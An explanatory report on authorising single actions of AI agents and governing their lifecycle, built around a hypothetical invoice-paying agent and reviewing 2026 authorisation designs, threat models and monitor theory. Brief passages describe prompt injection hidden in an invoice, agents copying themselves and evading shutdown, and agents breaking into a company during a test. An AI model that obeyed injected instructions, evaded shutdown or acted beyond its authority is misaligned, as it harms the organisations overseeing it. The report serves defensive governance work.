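# Authorising single decisions and governing the whole life of AI systems: what existing frameworks leave uncovered

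## What is the difference between authorising a decision and governing a system's life?

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions through software tools, with some independence from the person who uses it. It may send emails, change records in a database or pay bills. Organisations control agents with two sorts of rules. The first determines whether a single action may go ahead when the agent requests it. The second determines who may create the agent, change its parts, copy it, suspend it or shut it down.

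AI agents have spread faster than rules for authorising their decisions or governing their whole life. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, cites a study that counted 177,436 agent tools in public code repositories, all produced in the fifteen months to February 2026. Official guidance is still at the consultation stage. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) opened a project on agent identity and authorisation with a draft, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), much of which is a list of questions to industry. The project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, gives its status as "Soliciting Comments". According to the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report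 2025* (2025), it was too early to know whether identifiers for agents and user-set permissions would work at scale. Most of the technical designs come from 2026 preprints that report tests on constructed cases or no tests at all.

Researchers have also put more work into authorising single decisions than into governing a system's whole life. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found sophisticated mechanisms, some backed by mathematical proofs, close to the moment of action. It calls governance "the missing half of the lifecycle".

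### A payment agent and its year

Suppose a company builds an agent to pay its suppliers' invoices. In January the head of accounts becomes the agent's owner, the person accountable for it, and authorises it to spend 100 units in total. In March an engineer gives it a tool for editing suppliers' bank details. In May the company replaces the agent's underlying language model. In July an engineer starts a second copy to handle a backlog of invoices. In September the head of accounts leaves and nobody takes over as owner. In December the company retires the agent.

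The company is the agent's *principal*, the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. Writers on computer security often use the word more widely. Surapani and colleagues, for example, use it for anything whose authority or accountability matters when an agent calls a tool, including the agent itself. The relationship between the company and its agent resembles the one between a client and a broker, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) compares it with the legal concept of agency. An AI agent pursues another party's objectives, as a human agent does, but the technical definition does not require it to be a legal person, and the law has not developed the means of identification and enforcement for AI agents that it has for human agents.

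*AI Identity* (2026) distinguishes *authentication*, which establishes who or what is making a request, from *authorisation*, which determines what it may do. When the payment agent presents its credential, a digital proof of identity, the payment system authenticates it. A valid credential does not settle whether the agent may pay this particular invoice. The model's own choice to pay does not settle it either. Surapani and colleagues treat that choice as a proposal, on which the surrounding system must then decide. People often blur the line between authentication and authorisation by sharing their own passwords with agents. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post on agent identity, objects that this breaks accountability, because no one can then tell from the records whether the person or the agent acted.

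*Delegation* means passing some of one's authority to another person or agent. Bucci and Lu, in *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an unratified draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, start from the premise that no automated system generates its own authority. The payment agent's 100 units come from the head of accounts, whose own right to spend comes from the company. A *policy* states the conditions on that authority, such as which suppliers the agent may pay. Some component has to apply the policy and block payments that break it. *Revocation* means withdrawing authority before it expires. It takes effect only when that component is notified, and Bucci and Lu point out that a payment may already be under way by then, so the rules should state in advance whether it may finish.

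### Model, agent and running copy

People use "the AI" to mean three different things. A model is the trained system that produces text and plans, and thousands of unrelated customers may use the same one. An agent is a model together with its instructions, memory, tools and credentials. An instance is one running copy of an agent, usually working on one task or conversation. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), which despite its name is a proposal and not an adopted OpenID standard, defines each of the three separately. In the example, the company changes the model in May and the number of instances in July, and someone who spoke of "the payment agent" all year might miss both changes.

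The distinction has practical uses. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), an early argument for identifying instances, observed that user accounts separate the activities of different users' systems but not those of instances under the same account. An investigator with a complaint about one instance needs to tell them apart. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) show how hard it can be to count AI actors. They imagine a household that asks an agent to speed up its internet connection. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself, which consult agents built on other companies' models, and one of the agents involved breaks into a defence contractor's network. The case could involve one AI actor, eighteen, or more. They distinguish "thin" identity, which ties each action to a human principal, from "thick" identity, which sorts AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals of their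 own. Thin identity is enough for most questions about the payment agent, but it starts to fail in September.

Comparing files does not establish whether two systems are the same agent either. Zhu and Wang (2026) point out in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* that a company can install the same files twice, or restore them after revoking the agent's authority. In both cases, the agents have different authority even though their files are identical.

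### Two questions

*Point-in-time authorisation* is a decision about whether an action may happen now. According to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, a service has to decide whether a given agent may take a given action, for a given person or organisation, at a given time. The decision covers only that action, such as a single payment, and lapses with it. Many systems decide less often. *Faramesh* (2026), a design for checking every action before it runs, criticises identity systems that issue a credential and then let the agent act under it without further checks.

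*Lifecycle governance*, by contrast, concerns whether an agent should exist in its current form, with its current authority, and who answers for it. It consists of rules and records for *lifecycle events*, the changes in an agent's existence or make-up, such as its creation, modification, copying, suspension and termination. The answer stays in force until the next such event. Existing standards also separate authorisation from lifecycle management. Booth and colleagues list OAuth, which issues limited permissions to software, alongside SCIM, which creates, updates and revokes identities across systems, and note that SCIM provides neither authentication nor authorisation.

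Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, explain why checking an agent's actions is not enough to govern the agent itself. Starting from a single action such as a payment, they derive four questions: whether the organisation knows the agent exists, what the agent provably is, whether it may take the action, and what happened, in a form that outsiders can verify. They add a fifth question about the time between requests, which is what the agent is made of and whether that has changed. If someone replaced one of the agent's components yesterday with a compromised version, controls that handle the first four questions perfectly would still identify the agent, authorise its payments and record them without error. Oswal and Cadeddu work for a vendor, report no measurements, and have yet to connect their own tooling for the fifth question to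 the live system. But their point is logical and does not depend on measurements, because a check that takes the agent's identity as given cannot also establish that the identity still refers to the same thing.

The check could take in more facts, up to a point. Zhu and Wang mention certificates that become invalid when an agent's declared model, tools or permissions change. A payment system that required such a certificate would block the payment agent in May. Somebody would then have to decide whether to certify the agent with its new model. The check can apply that decision to every later payment, but it has no basis for making it.

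### Two meanings of "point in time"

A company that says it "authorised" its agent may mean either of two things, both of which happen at a point in time. NIST's glossary entry *Security Authorization* lists both. The first is verifying that a requested action "is approved for a specific entity". The second, which US government bodies call authorisation to operate, is a senior official's decision to let a whole system operate and to accept the risk.

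The payment system checks a single action each time it handles an invoice. The company signs off the whole agent for use once, in January. From here on, "point-in-time authorisation" means only the check on a single action, and "one-off approval" means the decision, before use, that a whole system may be sold or operated. One-off approval matters mainly in product law and security accreditation.

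A check on a payment uses current facts, but only about that payment. A one-off approval can cover the whole agent, including its tools, model and owner, but an approval given in January is out of date by the end of September if all three have changed. An approval can also become outdated during one long task. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that fixed permissions suit agents poorly because conditions that were right when a task began may stop being right while the agent is still working on it.

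### What a payment check would detect

Suppose the check verifies before each payment that the agent's credential is valid, that the supplier is on the approved list, and that the amount does not exceed what remains of the 100 units.

| Month | Event | Would the check detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| January | The company creates the agent | No. The check begins with the first payment request, and a valid credential satisfies it. |
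| March | An engineer adds the tool for editing bank details | No. An edit is not a payment, and the supplier's name stays on the approved list. |
| May | The company replaces the model | No, as long as the credential stays the same. |
| July | An engineer starts a second copy | Only if both copies draw on one running total. |
| September | The owner leaves | No. The credential remains valid. |
| December | The company retires the agent | Only if the company revokes the credentials of both copies and a payment request arrives afterwards. |

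The March change is easy to overlook because it doesn't require a code release. Surapani and colleagues say that a new tool should trigger a fresh approval because it expands what the agent can do while the agent looks the same. In the example, the agent can now change where a supplier's money goes and then send it there, and each payment will pass. Booth and colleagues raise a related open question about how to judge the sensitivity of data once an agent with new tools can combine it.

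Surapani and colleagues list a change of model among the events that should trigger revocation. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026), however, holds that a new model need not break an agent's authorised lineage, the record of which earlier version it descends from, provided that its memory, other lasting parts and authority carry over. Both can be right, since an agent may remain the same agent and still need a new approval before it handles money. In July, the two copies can spend 200 units between them if each has its own 100-unit limit, as Zhu and Wang show with a similar payment agent. A single running total would limit their combined spending to 100, but if the copies also share a credential, the company could not tell which of them had paid.

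Older delegation systems assume that a person is present, or at least logged in, when a transaction starts. That assumption fails for an agent that pays invoices overnight. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a standing delegation instead, a long-lived grant from the human owner under which the system issues short-lived authority for each cycle of work. If the owner were the head of accounts and left, the agent could go on receiving fresh authority for months unless somebody revoked the grant or the policy required a current owner. Nothing in a payment request would show that the owner had left.

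The check can do more to enforce retirement than any other event, but the company has to know what it is retiring. If it forgets the July copy and that copy has its own credential, payments continue. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a far more serious version, in which agents copy themselves, evade shutdown and keep running after the organisation believes it has decommissioned them. A forgotten copy can keep running without any of these abilities. Ending an agent properly also involves more than blocking it. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a reference design, requires termination to leave a final state and evidence, which deleting the process would not do.

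### What "legitimate" means

A lifecycle event in the agent's year was *legitimate* if someone entitled to make the change made it under the rules then in force, with any evidence those rules required. A legitimate change could still be unwise, unsafe or morally wrong. Bucci and Lu use the word in much the same way when they describe authority as "the legitimate right to act". They add that a system can stay within its authority and still do harm if people set its limits badly.

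A step is legitimate if it followed the rules in force at the time, so a company with careless rules can still have a record of only legitimate steps. Suppose that in March the company's rules let the head of accounts approve new tools alone, and she approved the one for editing bank details. Her approval was a mistake, but it was legitimate. If an engineer had swapped in a safer model in May without the required approval, that step would have been illegitimate even though it improved the agent. If the company decides in June that two managers must approve every new tool, the March approval remains legitimate, though the company would do well to review it.

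*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* sets a stricter standard. It separates what an agent is able to do from what it has *justified authority* to do, and holds that an agent may have legitimate access to everything it needs while current evidence about its reliability no longer supports letting it act. This standard is reasonable for deciding about the next payment, but it is hard to apply to a change made months ago because it requires judging what people should have believed then. By contrast, records can show whether the person who changed the model in May had the right to do so, if the company kept them.

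## How is a single action by an AI agent authorised?

Computer security had a model for checking single actions long before AI agents existed. In a 1972 study for the US Air Force on protecting shared computers from malicious users, James P. Anderson described a *reference monitor*, a component that checks every attempt by a program to reach data or another program. Programs must be unable to bypass the monitor, nobody must be able to tamper with it, and it must be small enough to analyse and test completely.

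Security engineers use the term *complete mediation* when no action can bypass the check. For the payment agent, this means that no payment can reach the bank without passing the check. Surapani and colleagues apply the principle to every *tool invocation*, meaning any request from a model that makes an outside system read, write, send or compute something.

Many systems divide the monitor's work between two components. A *decision point* checks the request against the policy, and an *enforcement point* lets the action through or blocks it. The company could write its spending rules only once by running one decision point for all its agents, with separate enforcement points at the bank connection, the supplier database and the email server. But each enforcement point must be able to verify that an approval came from the decision point and covers this particular action. Surapani and colleagues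 trace one refused tool call from the user's instruction to the audit record, and show that the outcome depends on where the enforcement point is placed.

### One payment through Faramesh

Suppose the payment agent proposes in February to pay a printing firm 30 units for invoice 118. It has already spent 60 of its 100 units, so 40 remain. The company's policy allows payments to approved suppliers within that limit, but a payment above 25 units needs a manager's approval.

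A language model may word the same proposal differently each time, so Faramesh first converts it into a standard form. The form has fields for who is acting, the system affected, the operation, the specific resource, the details, the possible extent of the damage and the context. It leaves out the agent's reasons for the proposal. In an example from *Faramesh*, two requests to refund a customer 500 dollars list the same details in different orders but produce the same form. The system then calculates a *hash* of the form, a short code that changes if the contents change, for example from 30 units to 35.

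The decision point applies a function to the standard form:

B(A, P, S) → permit, defer or deny

Here A is the action in standard form, P is the policy, and S is the state, meaning the current facts the policy depends on, such as how much money remains. The action may run if and only if the result is "permit". The same action, policy and state always give the same result, and the language model plays no part in the calculation.

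The printing firm is an approved supplier and 30 units is within the remaining 40, but the payment exceeds 25 units, so the result is "defer" and the payment waits. If the manager approves it, Faramesh adds her approval to the state and runs the function again, rather than releasing the money directly. If the agent had spent another 20 units while she was deciding, only 20 would remain, and the second result would be "deny" despite her approval.

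If the second result is "permit", Faramesh issues a signed permit that contains the hash. The enforcement point at the bank connection compares this hash with the hash of the requested payment and rejects any payment without a matching permit. A permit can have an expiry time and be limited to one use, and the company can revoke it before the payment runs.

Each decision also produces a record. *Faramesh* includes a sample record for an email that the system deferred. The table shows it alongside what the same fields would contain for the payment.

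| Field | Value in the email sample | What it would hold for the payment |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence number | 17 | The decision's place in the log |
| Hash of the action | 6f3c8c1a...d2b9 | A code for "pay the printing firm 30 units for invoice 118" |
| Policy version | policies:v12 | The spending rules in force in February |
| Hash of the state | 9b7e01...11a0 | A code for the 40 remaining units and the other facts used |
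| Decision | DEFER | DEFER, until the manager answers |
| Time | 1737169200 | The time of the decision, in seconds since 1970 |
| Hash of the previous record | b5a92d...e410 | A link to the decision before |

The last field joins the records into a chain, so deleting or reordering a record breaks the chain. If Faramesh cannot produce a valid record, perhaps because the policy is missing or the decision point has crashed, it treats the payment as denied, which engineers call *failing closed*.

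Nobody can recover the payment or the state from their hashes, so an auditor who wants to repeat the decision needs the originals, which the company has to store. The log also covers only decisions, so it can show that Faramesh permitted the payment but not that the bank carried it out.

### Putting the limits into the credential

Faramesh requires each tool to check for a permit before it acts. *OpenKedge* (He and Yu, 2026) puts an action's limits into a temporary credential, so that a cloud service's existing access controls can enforce them.

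Under OpenKedge, the agent submits an *intent*, a statement of the intended result, such as "invoice 118 is paid", rather than a payment order. The system gathers current facts about the invoice and the supplier, and a policy engine then approves the intent, rejects it or passes it to a person. An approved intent becomes an *execution contract*, C = (a, R, T), where a is the permitted action, R is the set of resources it may touch and T is the time limit. OpenKedge then creates a temporary credential with the same limits. For the payment, the credential might allow only one transfer, to the printing firm, within the next five minutes. The system records the intent, the facts, the decision, the contract and the result as linked entries in a log.

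OpenKedge also settles clashes between requests. Suppose a manager proposes to mark invoice 118 as disputed just as the agent proposes to pay it. The system gives each proposal a priority:

Priority = α × authority + β × trust

Authority depends on the proposer's role, and trust is a score between 0 and 1 that reflects past performance. The company chooses the weights α and β. Proposals that are too old cannot displace recent ones, and the system passes ties to a person. He and Yu give no formula for the trust score, so a company that adopted the design would have to devise one, and its choice would determine the outcome of some clashes between proposals.

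### Requiring several evaluators to agree

If OpenKedge's policy engine wrongly approves a payment, the system creates a valid credential for it. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (He and Yu, 2026) adds a layer in which several evaluators must agree before the system issues any authority. He and Yu call the result *proof-derived authorisation*.

The system first assembles a file called a *justification proof*, which lists the proposed change, the relevant facts, the policies that apply, the level of risk and the most authority that an approval could confer. The file is neither a mathematical proof nor the agent's own explanation. Several evaluators then examine the same file separately. The prototype has seven: two apply policies, two check the state of connected systems, one assesses risk, one simulates the effects, and one refers the case to a person.

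Each evaluator approves, rejects or abstains. A low-risk change needs three approvals from at least two kinds of evaluator, and a high-risk change needs four from at least three kinds. When the change affects a protected resource, the human reviewer and the evaluators that check connected systems can veto it. The system rejects a request if an evaluator with a veto objects, or if the number of rejections reaches a set limit. It escalates any request that is not rejected but lacks enough approvals.

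After an approval, the system creates an *execution identity*, a temporary credential whose limits can be narrower than those in the file but never wider. In the prototype, the median lifetime of a credential for a destructive action is 300 seconds. Just before the action runs, the system checks any remaining conditions, such as whether a server the agent is about to shut down has stopped receiving traffic. For invoice 118, the system would check that nobody has paid it in the meantime.

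This arrangement protects the company when only one evaluator fails. If all the evaluators read the same out-of-date supplier list, they may all approve the same bad payment. He and Yu accept that evaluators with a shared data source or blind spot offer less protection than the same number of independent evaluators would.

### What the authors tested

All the results for these designs come from their own authors, who used requests that they had constructed.

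*Faramesh* reports tests on a single workstation. The median decision took 2.24 milliseconds, and 95% took no more than 9.61 milliseconds. Ten thousand versions of the same request all produced the same hash. When 64 processes sent a million duplicate requests, no action ran twice. All 10,000 attempts to call a tool directly, without a permit, failed. The system also denied or deferred the action in all 200 tests of timeouts and emergency stops.

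*Faramesh* measures "coverage" by counting the actions that ran without a valid permit, and reports a coverage of 0.9993 in normal operation. Read literally, this means that about 7 in every 10,000 attempts ran without a valid permit, which fits poorly with the finding that every listed bypass attempt failed. The paper attributes the shortfall in coverage to deliberate faults and malformed requests in the test program, but does not reconcile the two results.

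In one of the simulated cases He and Yu describe for OpenKedge, an agent proposed deleting a server it took to be unused, and the policy engine refused because other services depended on the server. In another, the engine stopped an agent from cutting capacity during peak traffic. He and Yu report that the system kept unsafe changes contained in all their simulations, but they do not give the number of attempts or compare OpenKedge with any other system. They measured speed and consistency. Evaluating the policy took 11 milliseconds on average, the system handled up to 3,200 changes a second, and repeated runs of the same 10,000 proposals ended in the same state.

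The tests of proof-derived authorisation are more informative because they include comparisons. He and Yu generated 10,000 requests to change cloud systems, 2,400 of them unsafe. They ran the same requests through one system with standing credentials and ordinary logs, and through another that checked a policy first but still acted with a standing credential.

| Measure | Proof-derived authorisation | Policy check, standing credential | Standing credential only |
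|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests blocked or escalated | 100% | 86% | 0% |
| Attempts to go beyond an approval refused | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Average number of resources within reach | 1 | 450 | 450 |
| Decisions that auditors could reconstruct | 99.9% | 58.7% | 23.0% |

He and Yu also removed parts of the system one at a time. With a single evaluator in place of the vote, 61 of 200 malformed evaluations would have led to an approval. Without the execution identity, all 300 attempts to go beyond an approval could have succeeded, even though the decisions were unchanged. This result supports limiting the credential as well as checking the request.

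The 100% in the first row is less impressive than it looks, because a system that refused everything would also block 100% of unsafe requests. The figure also includes escalations as successes, and He and Yu do not report how many requests the system escalated. They say that it handled all 2,000 emergency requests, but they give no overall rate of wrongful refusals among the 7,600 acceptable requests.

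The comparison is also inconsistent about why the policy check let 336 unsafe requests through. He and Yu attribute these to out-of-date or missing information, but the check also stopped none of the 300 attempts to go beyond an approval, which they include in the same 2,400. If both figures are right, at most 36 of the 336 could have had the causes they name.

Proof-derived authorisation took 58.3 milliseconds per decision on average, and 99% of decisions took no more than 171.3 milliseconds. That is slower than Faramesh's figure, though the two systems did different work on different machines. Neither figure includes the minutes or hours a manager might take to answer.

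None of these evaluations used requests from a working business, had an independent team attack the system, or measured whether the policies were right. *Faramesh* defends constructed requests by arguing that real logs already reflect past decisions and cannot show what a different policy would have done. That is a good reason to use constructed requests when testing whether the function gives consistent answers, but they cannot show how many unguarded routes to the bank a typical company has.

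### What a check before each action does well

The main advantage of authorising each action is that a check can stop a mistake before it happens. For example, it can stop a payment to the wrong account, which monitoring software can report only after the money has left. This matters most when nobody can reverse the action.

The company also does not need to know why the agent is trying to pay. If an invoice contains hidden instructions to send 30 units to a stranger and the agent obeys, the payment fails because the stranger is not an approved supplier. The decision point does not have to detect the trick, and the payment would also fail if the agent had made an honest mistake or was pursuing an aim of its own. He and Yu assume that attackers will succeed in taking over an agent's reasoning, so they designed OpenKedge to limit the damage.

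Ignoring the agent's reasons has a drawback. *Faramesh* shows that the decision function cannot distinguish two proposals with the same standard form, however different the reasoning behind them. For example, a payment for a genuine invoice and a payment for a good forgery can look identical to the function.

The records also let an outside auditor check decisions without access to the agent's prompts or reasoning. The auditor can run the decision function again on the stored payment, policy and state, and see whether the answer matches the record. The company can also apply a new policy to old requests without making the payments again. If it were considering lowering the approval threshold from 25 units to 15, it could count how many of last month's payments would have needed a manager's approval. *Faramesh* reports that some past decisions changed from "permit" to "deny" under a stricter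 policy, but does not give a number.

Keeping all the evidence for a decision together helps auditors reconstruct it. When He and Yu removed the linked record from their system, the share of decisions that auditors could reconstruct fell from 99.9% to 52.1%. However, each record covers only one action, and evidence for an agent's whole history would also have to cover changes to the agent itself. Someone who controls the entire log could also rewrite it and recalculate every hash that links the records. An outsider could detect this only by keeping a separate copy of at least the latest hash.

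### What the check depends on

Without complete mediation, the check protects very little. If the payment agent can open a web browser with the company's bank password saved in it, it can pay through the bank's website without asking for a permit. *Faramesh* acknowledges that its guarantee against bypass does not hold when such a route exists. The company can close many of these routes by keeping its credentials away from the agent and releasing a temporary one only after an approval, as OpenKedge and proof-derived authorisation do. To close the route in this example, it must first find the password saved in the browser.

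How well the check is protected from tampering depends partly on where it runs. Faramesh can run inside the same program as the agent, which reduces delay but assumes that the machine is secure. An agent with permission to edit files on that machine might be able to alter the check. If the check ran as a separate service between the agent and the bank, it would be harder for the agent to reach.

Anderson's condition about size is difficult to meet in a modern cloud system. The prototype of proof-derived authorisation has about 4,500 lines of code, including 550 for testing, few enough for a small team to review. But it also relies on cloud services to issue credentials, run evaluators and store records, and on several databases for its facts. He and Yu assume that nobody has compromised the verification system. They also note that the developers of Cedar, a language for writing access policies,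 have machine-checked proofs about its policy engine. Such proofs are valuable, but they do not show that the supplier list is accurate.

The policy also has to be right. Faramesh guarantees that the same request under the same conditions gets the same answer, so a bad policy will give the same bad answer every time. People write OpenKedge's rules by hand, which He and Yu list as a limitation because it depends on the rule-writers' foresight. One of their sample rules, written in Cedar, is meant to give human decisions priority over those of agents. It forbids an agent to change a business's operating status if the owner changed it within the past hour and the agent's trust score is below 0.8. The rule would therefore not stop an agent with a score of 0.9 from reversing the owner's decision a minute later. If a company copied the rule expecting it always to put human decisions first, the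 policy engine could not detect the mistake.

The decision point also has to rely on a description of the payment. If the standard form contains the supplier's name but not the account number, the agent could use the bank-details tool it gains in March to redirect the money without changing the hash. Adding the account number would help if the policy compares it with a record that the agent cannot edit. Similar problems can arise when the system treats two names as equivalent. In *Faramesh*, a list of aliases lets the system treat "billing" and "svc_billing" as the same service. An error in a list of suppliers could make it treat two different firms as one.

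Leaving out a detail can also block legitimate payments, because Faramesh uses the hash to stop an action from running twice. If the form omitted the invoice number, two genuine invoices for 30 units from the same printing firm could have the same hash, and the system might refuse the second as a duplicate. *Faramesh* does not guarantee that the standard form reflects an action's real consequences. Whoever connects a tool to the check has to know which details of its actions matter and include them in the form.

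## Why can an agent pass every check and still act without authority?

A check uses the facts available when it runs, and the action takes effect afterwards. If a relevant fact changes in between, the action can go ahead even though it would now fail the check. Computer scientists call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* error. In the classic case, a program confirms that a user may open a file, but someone swaps the file for another before the program opens it.

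The gap between an AI agent's authorisation and its action can last milliseconds or months. Faramesh keeps it short by running its decision function again after a manager approves a payment. If a company checks the payment agent's authority only when the agent logs in, the gap can last a whole working day. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* cites a case from OWASP, which publishes security guidance. A purchasing agent gets authorisation for a purchase, the user's spending limit then falls, and the agent completes the purchase under the old authorisation.

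Checking more often does not help if the check does not cover the fact that changed. For example, none of the data used in the payment check changes when the agent's owner leaves.

### Five ways delegated authority fails

Bucci's *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* lists ways authority can fail while the software works as designed. The document is an editor's draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, which has not ratified it. Bucci sorts the failures into five categories, shown here with examples from the payment agent.

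| What fails | How it fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds | A grant is wider or lasts longer than the task requires, or grows as agents pass it on | The January grant has no end date |
| Attestation | No record ties an action to the grant that permitted it | The bank's log shows a payment but not whose authority the agent used |
| Enforcement | The system checks authority at login and not at each action | The agent logs in at 8 a.m. and pays invoices all day |
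| Authentication | An attacker steals the agent's identity, or the system treats proof of identity as proof of authority | The bank accepts any payment that comes with a valid credential |
| Interpretation | The agent follows an instruction but defeats its purpose | An engineer tells the agent to clear the backlog, and it pays invoices that the company is disputing |

All five get worse with time, because the conditions behind a grant drift further from those at the moment of action.

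Bucci describes a real attestation failure in which a system signed the authorisation and the request separately, so an attacker could attach a different request to a genuine authorisation. A single signature covering both fixed the flaw. Faramesh guards against the same attack by putting the hash of the payment inside the permit.

Bucci uses the term *ghost execution* for cases where valid credentials keep authorising actions after their purpose has ended. Suppose the second copy of the payment agent clears the backlog in August, but its credential lasts until December. Until then, the copy can still pay any invoice that reaches it. Automatic renewal makes this worse, because a system can renew a credential without anyone checking whether the task is finished. Bucci therefore wants standards to track the life of the task, or *mission*, separately from the life of the credential. An expiry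 date limits how long an outdated grant can do harm, but the grant should end as soon as it is no longer justified.

Revocation can also arrive late. If the company revokes the copy's credential at noon and the enforcement point refreshes its list of valid credentials every hour, a payment at 12:40 may still pass. Bucci accepts that a request can always arrive while a revocation is in transit, but wants the enforcement point to look up the current state of the authority before acting. If it can't, it should refuse, unless the designers have justified an exception, such as emergency access. Under that rule, a network fault can stop legitimate payments.

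Separate grants can add up to more authority than anyone intended. In the payment agent's case, one manager might have allowed it to pay suppliers and another to edit their bank details, without either knowing of the other's decision. Bucci finds no component that adds up all the active grants when an agent acts. Bucci does not propose to forbid combinations of grants, many of which are useful, or to stop agents from delegating, because a ban on delegation would encourage them to share credentials.

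Several agents can combine their authority in the same way. In August 2026, the evaluation organisation METR described how OpenAI's agents had broken into the company Hugging Face during a test that July. OpenAI had authorised the test but not the agents' joint conduct.

In Bucci's clearest example of authority failing without a break-in, a person and an agent together wrote a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. They submitted it through an open route without the working group's authorisation. The technical record showed a valid contributor. The draft came to light through an automated notification, not a review.

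### The payment agent after its owner leaves

Suppose the head of accounts leaves on 30 September. The company's rules require every agent to have a current owner and suspend an agent's authority while it has none. Nobody appoints a successor or revokes the credential.

On 3 October the printing firm sends an invoice for 8 units. The agent has 10 of its 100 units left. Its credential is valid, the printing firm is on the approved list, and the amount is too small to need a manager's approval. The decision function returns "permit", the enforcement point finds that the hashes match, and the bank pays. An auditor who reruns the function on the stored payment, policy and state will get the same answer.

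Under the company's rules, however, the agent had no authority to pay. The rule about owners was in a staff handbook, not in the policy the function applied, and the owner's departure was recorded in the personnel system, not in the state the function read. The function made no error, and running it again just before the payment would have changed nothing.

If the company had attached the grant to the post of head of accounts rather than to the person holding it, the grant might have lasted until a successor arrived. The October payment would then have been authorised, although no particular person would answer for it. The log entry for the payment would look the same in both cases.

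Bucci proposes that systems track *subject agency state*, meaning how far the person who granted an agent authority can still direct, confirm or revoke what it does. The state can be normal, temporarily unavailable, impaired, unresponsive or permanently incapacitated. If the person is impaired, the system holds back new instructions and allows only actions that the person approved in advance for that situation. If the person is unresponsive, authority passes to someone they have already named.

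This scheme suits an agent that manages an elderly person's bank account better than it suits the payment agent. The head of accounts is healthy and easy to reach, so she would count as "normal", but she no longer has the right to instruct the agent. Bucci expects ordinary revocation to handle institutional changes like this, but in the example nobody revoked anything. The company would need to track separately whether the owner still holds the post.

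That fact is also easier to establish than impairment. Bucci would infer a person's state from signs such as responsiveness and changes in behaviour. This requires monitoring the owner as well as the agent, and it leaves open who should have the authority to declare someone impaired. The draft mentions working implementations but reports no error rates, which matter because a false alarm could lock people out of their own agents.

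### What a monitor can enforce

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) works out which rules a monitor can enforce in principle by checking a running program step by step and stopping it when it is about to break a rule. Such a monitor has information about what the program has done and is about to do, but not about what it will do later or would have done in other circumstances.

Let σ be a history of the program's steps and let P(σ) mean that the history is acceptable. Schneider showed that a monitor can enforce a rule only if the rule meets three conditions:

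- **It judges each history by itself.** A system obeys the rule if P(σ) holds for every history σ that it can produce. "Payments must not reveal which customers are in debt" fails this condition, because what a payment reveals depends on what the agent would have paid if the customers' debts had been different.
- **A bad beginning stays bad.** If P(τ) is false for a finite history τ, it is false for every continuation of τ. "The agent recovers every overpayment" fails, because a later refund can put an overpayment right. The monitor cannot wait for the refund, since the program might stop before making it.
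- **Every violation shows after a finite number of steps.** If P(σ) is false, then P is already false for the first *i* steps of σ, for some number *i*.

Rules that meet all three conditions are *safety properties*, a technical term for requirements that some definite bad thing never happens. A safety property need not involve preventing harm.

"The agent does nothing after 31 December" is a safety property, because the first action in January would break it and the monitor can block that action. "This agent is eventually retired" is not a safety property, because however long the agent has run, the company could still retire it tomorrow, so the monitor never reaches a moment when the rule is definitely broken.

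A monitor still cannot enforce some safety properties. The rule "The company retires the agent by 31 December" is broken at a definite moment, but the monitor cannot prevent this because it can stop only the agent, and the date will pass anyway. Schneider makes this point about a rule that no user may wait longer than a set number of seconds for a resource. If the rule counts the program's steps instead of seconds, a monitor can enforce it by stopping the program.

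| Rule for the payment agent | Safety property? | Can a monitor enforce it by stopping the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| It never pays a supplier who is not on the list | Yes | Yes |
| It never spends more than 100 units in total | Yes | Yes, if the monitor sees all spending |
| It never pays without a current owner | Yes | Yes, if the monitor sees who the owner is |
| It does nothing after 31 December | Yes | Yes, if the monitor has a reliable clock |
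| The company retires it by 31 December | Yes | No |
| The company eventually retires it | No | No |

The budget rule shows that a monitor can take past actions into account. Schneider's simplest example forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file, so the monitor needs to remember only whether the program has read one. For a budget, it needs a running total. After payments a₁ to aₙ, it permits the next payment only if

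a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ + aₙ₊₁ ≤ 100

Schneider did not expect memory to be a practical obstacle. Which events reach the monitor matters more. He also showed that several monitors working together enforce all their separate rules and nothing more. Separate monitors for the two copies of the payment agent would therefore enforce a limit on each copy but not on their combined total.

A monitor can also cover more than everyday actions. In Schneider's model of access control, the events include creating and deleting users and granting and removing rights, and the monitor keeps a current list of users and their rights. He saw no value in separating such changes from ordinary use. By the same reasoning, a monitor could refuse to connect the bank-details tool in March, or to start the second copy in July, until the change was approved. The company would have to route those changes through the monitor,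 because a check on payments alone would miss them.

A monitor that was notified that the head of accounts had left could block the October payment, but it could not make the company appoint a new owner. Schneider's result applies to monitors that can only stop a program. A monitor that can also take other actions can enforce some further rules. For example, it could start the shutdown procedure itself on 31 December, provided someone had authorised it to do so.

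### Deciding again during use

Traditional access control checks permission once, before access begins. *The UCONABC Usage Control Model* (Park and Sandhu, 2004) proposed *usage control*, in which the system can keep checking permission during access and withdraw it partway through.

Their model uses three kinds of test. *Authorisations* depend on facts about the user and the resource, such as a role or a credit balance. *Obligations* are things someone must do, such as accepting terms before reading a document. *Conditions* concern the surroundings, such as the time of day or whether the system is under attack. The system can apply each test before or during use. It can update the stored facts before, during or after use, or not at all. That makes 24 combinations, of which Park and Sandhu considered 16 useful. They excluded, for example, updating a balance during use when nothing will check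 it until the next request.

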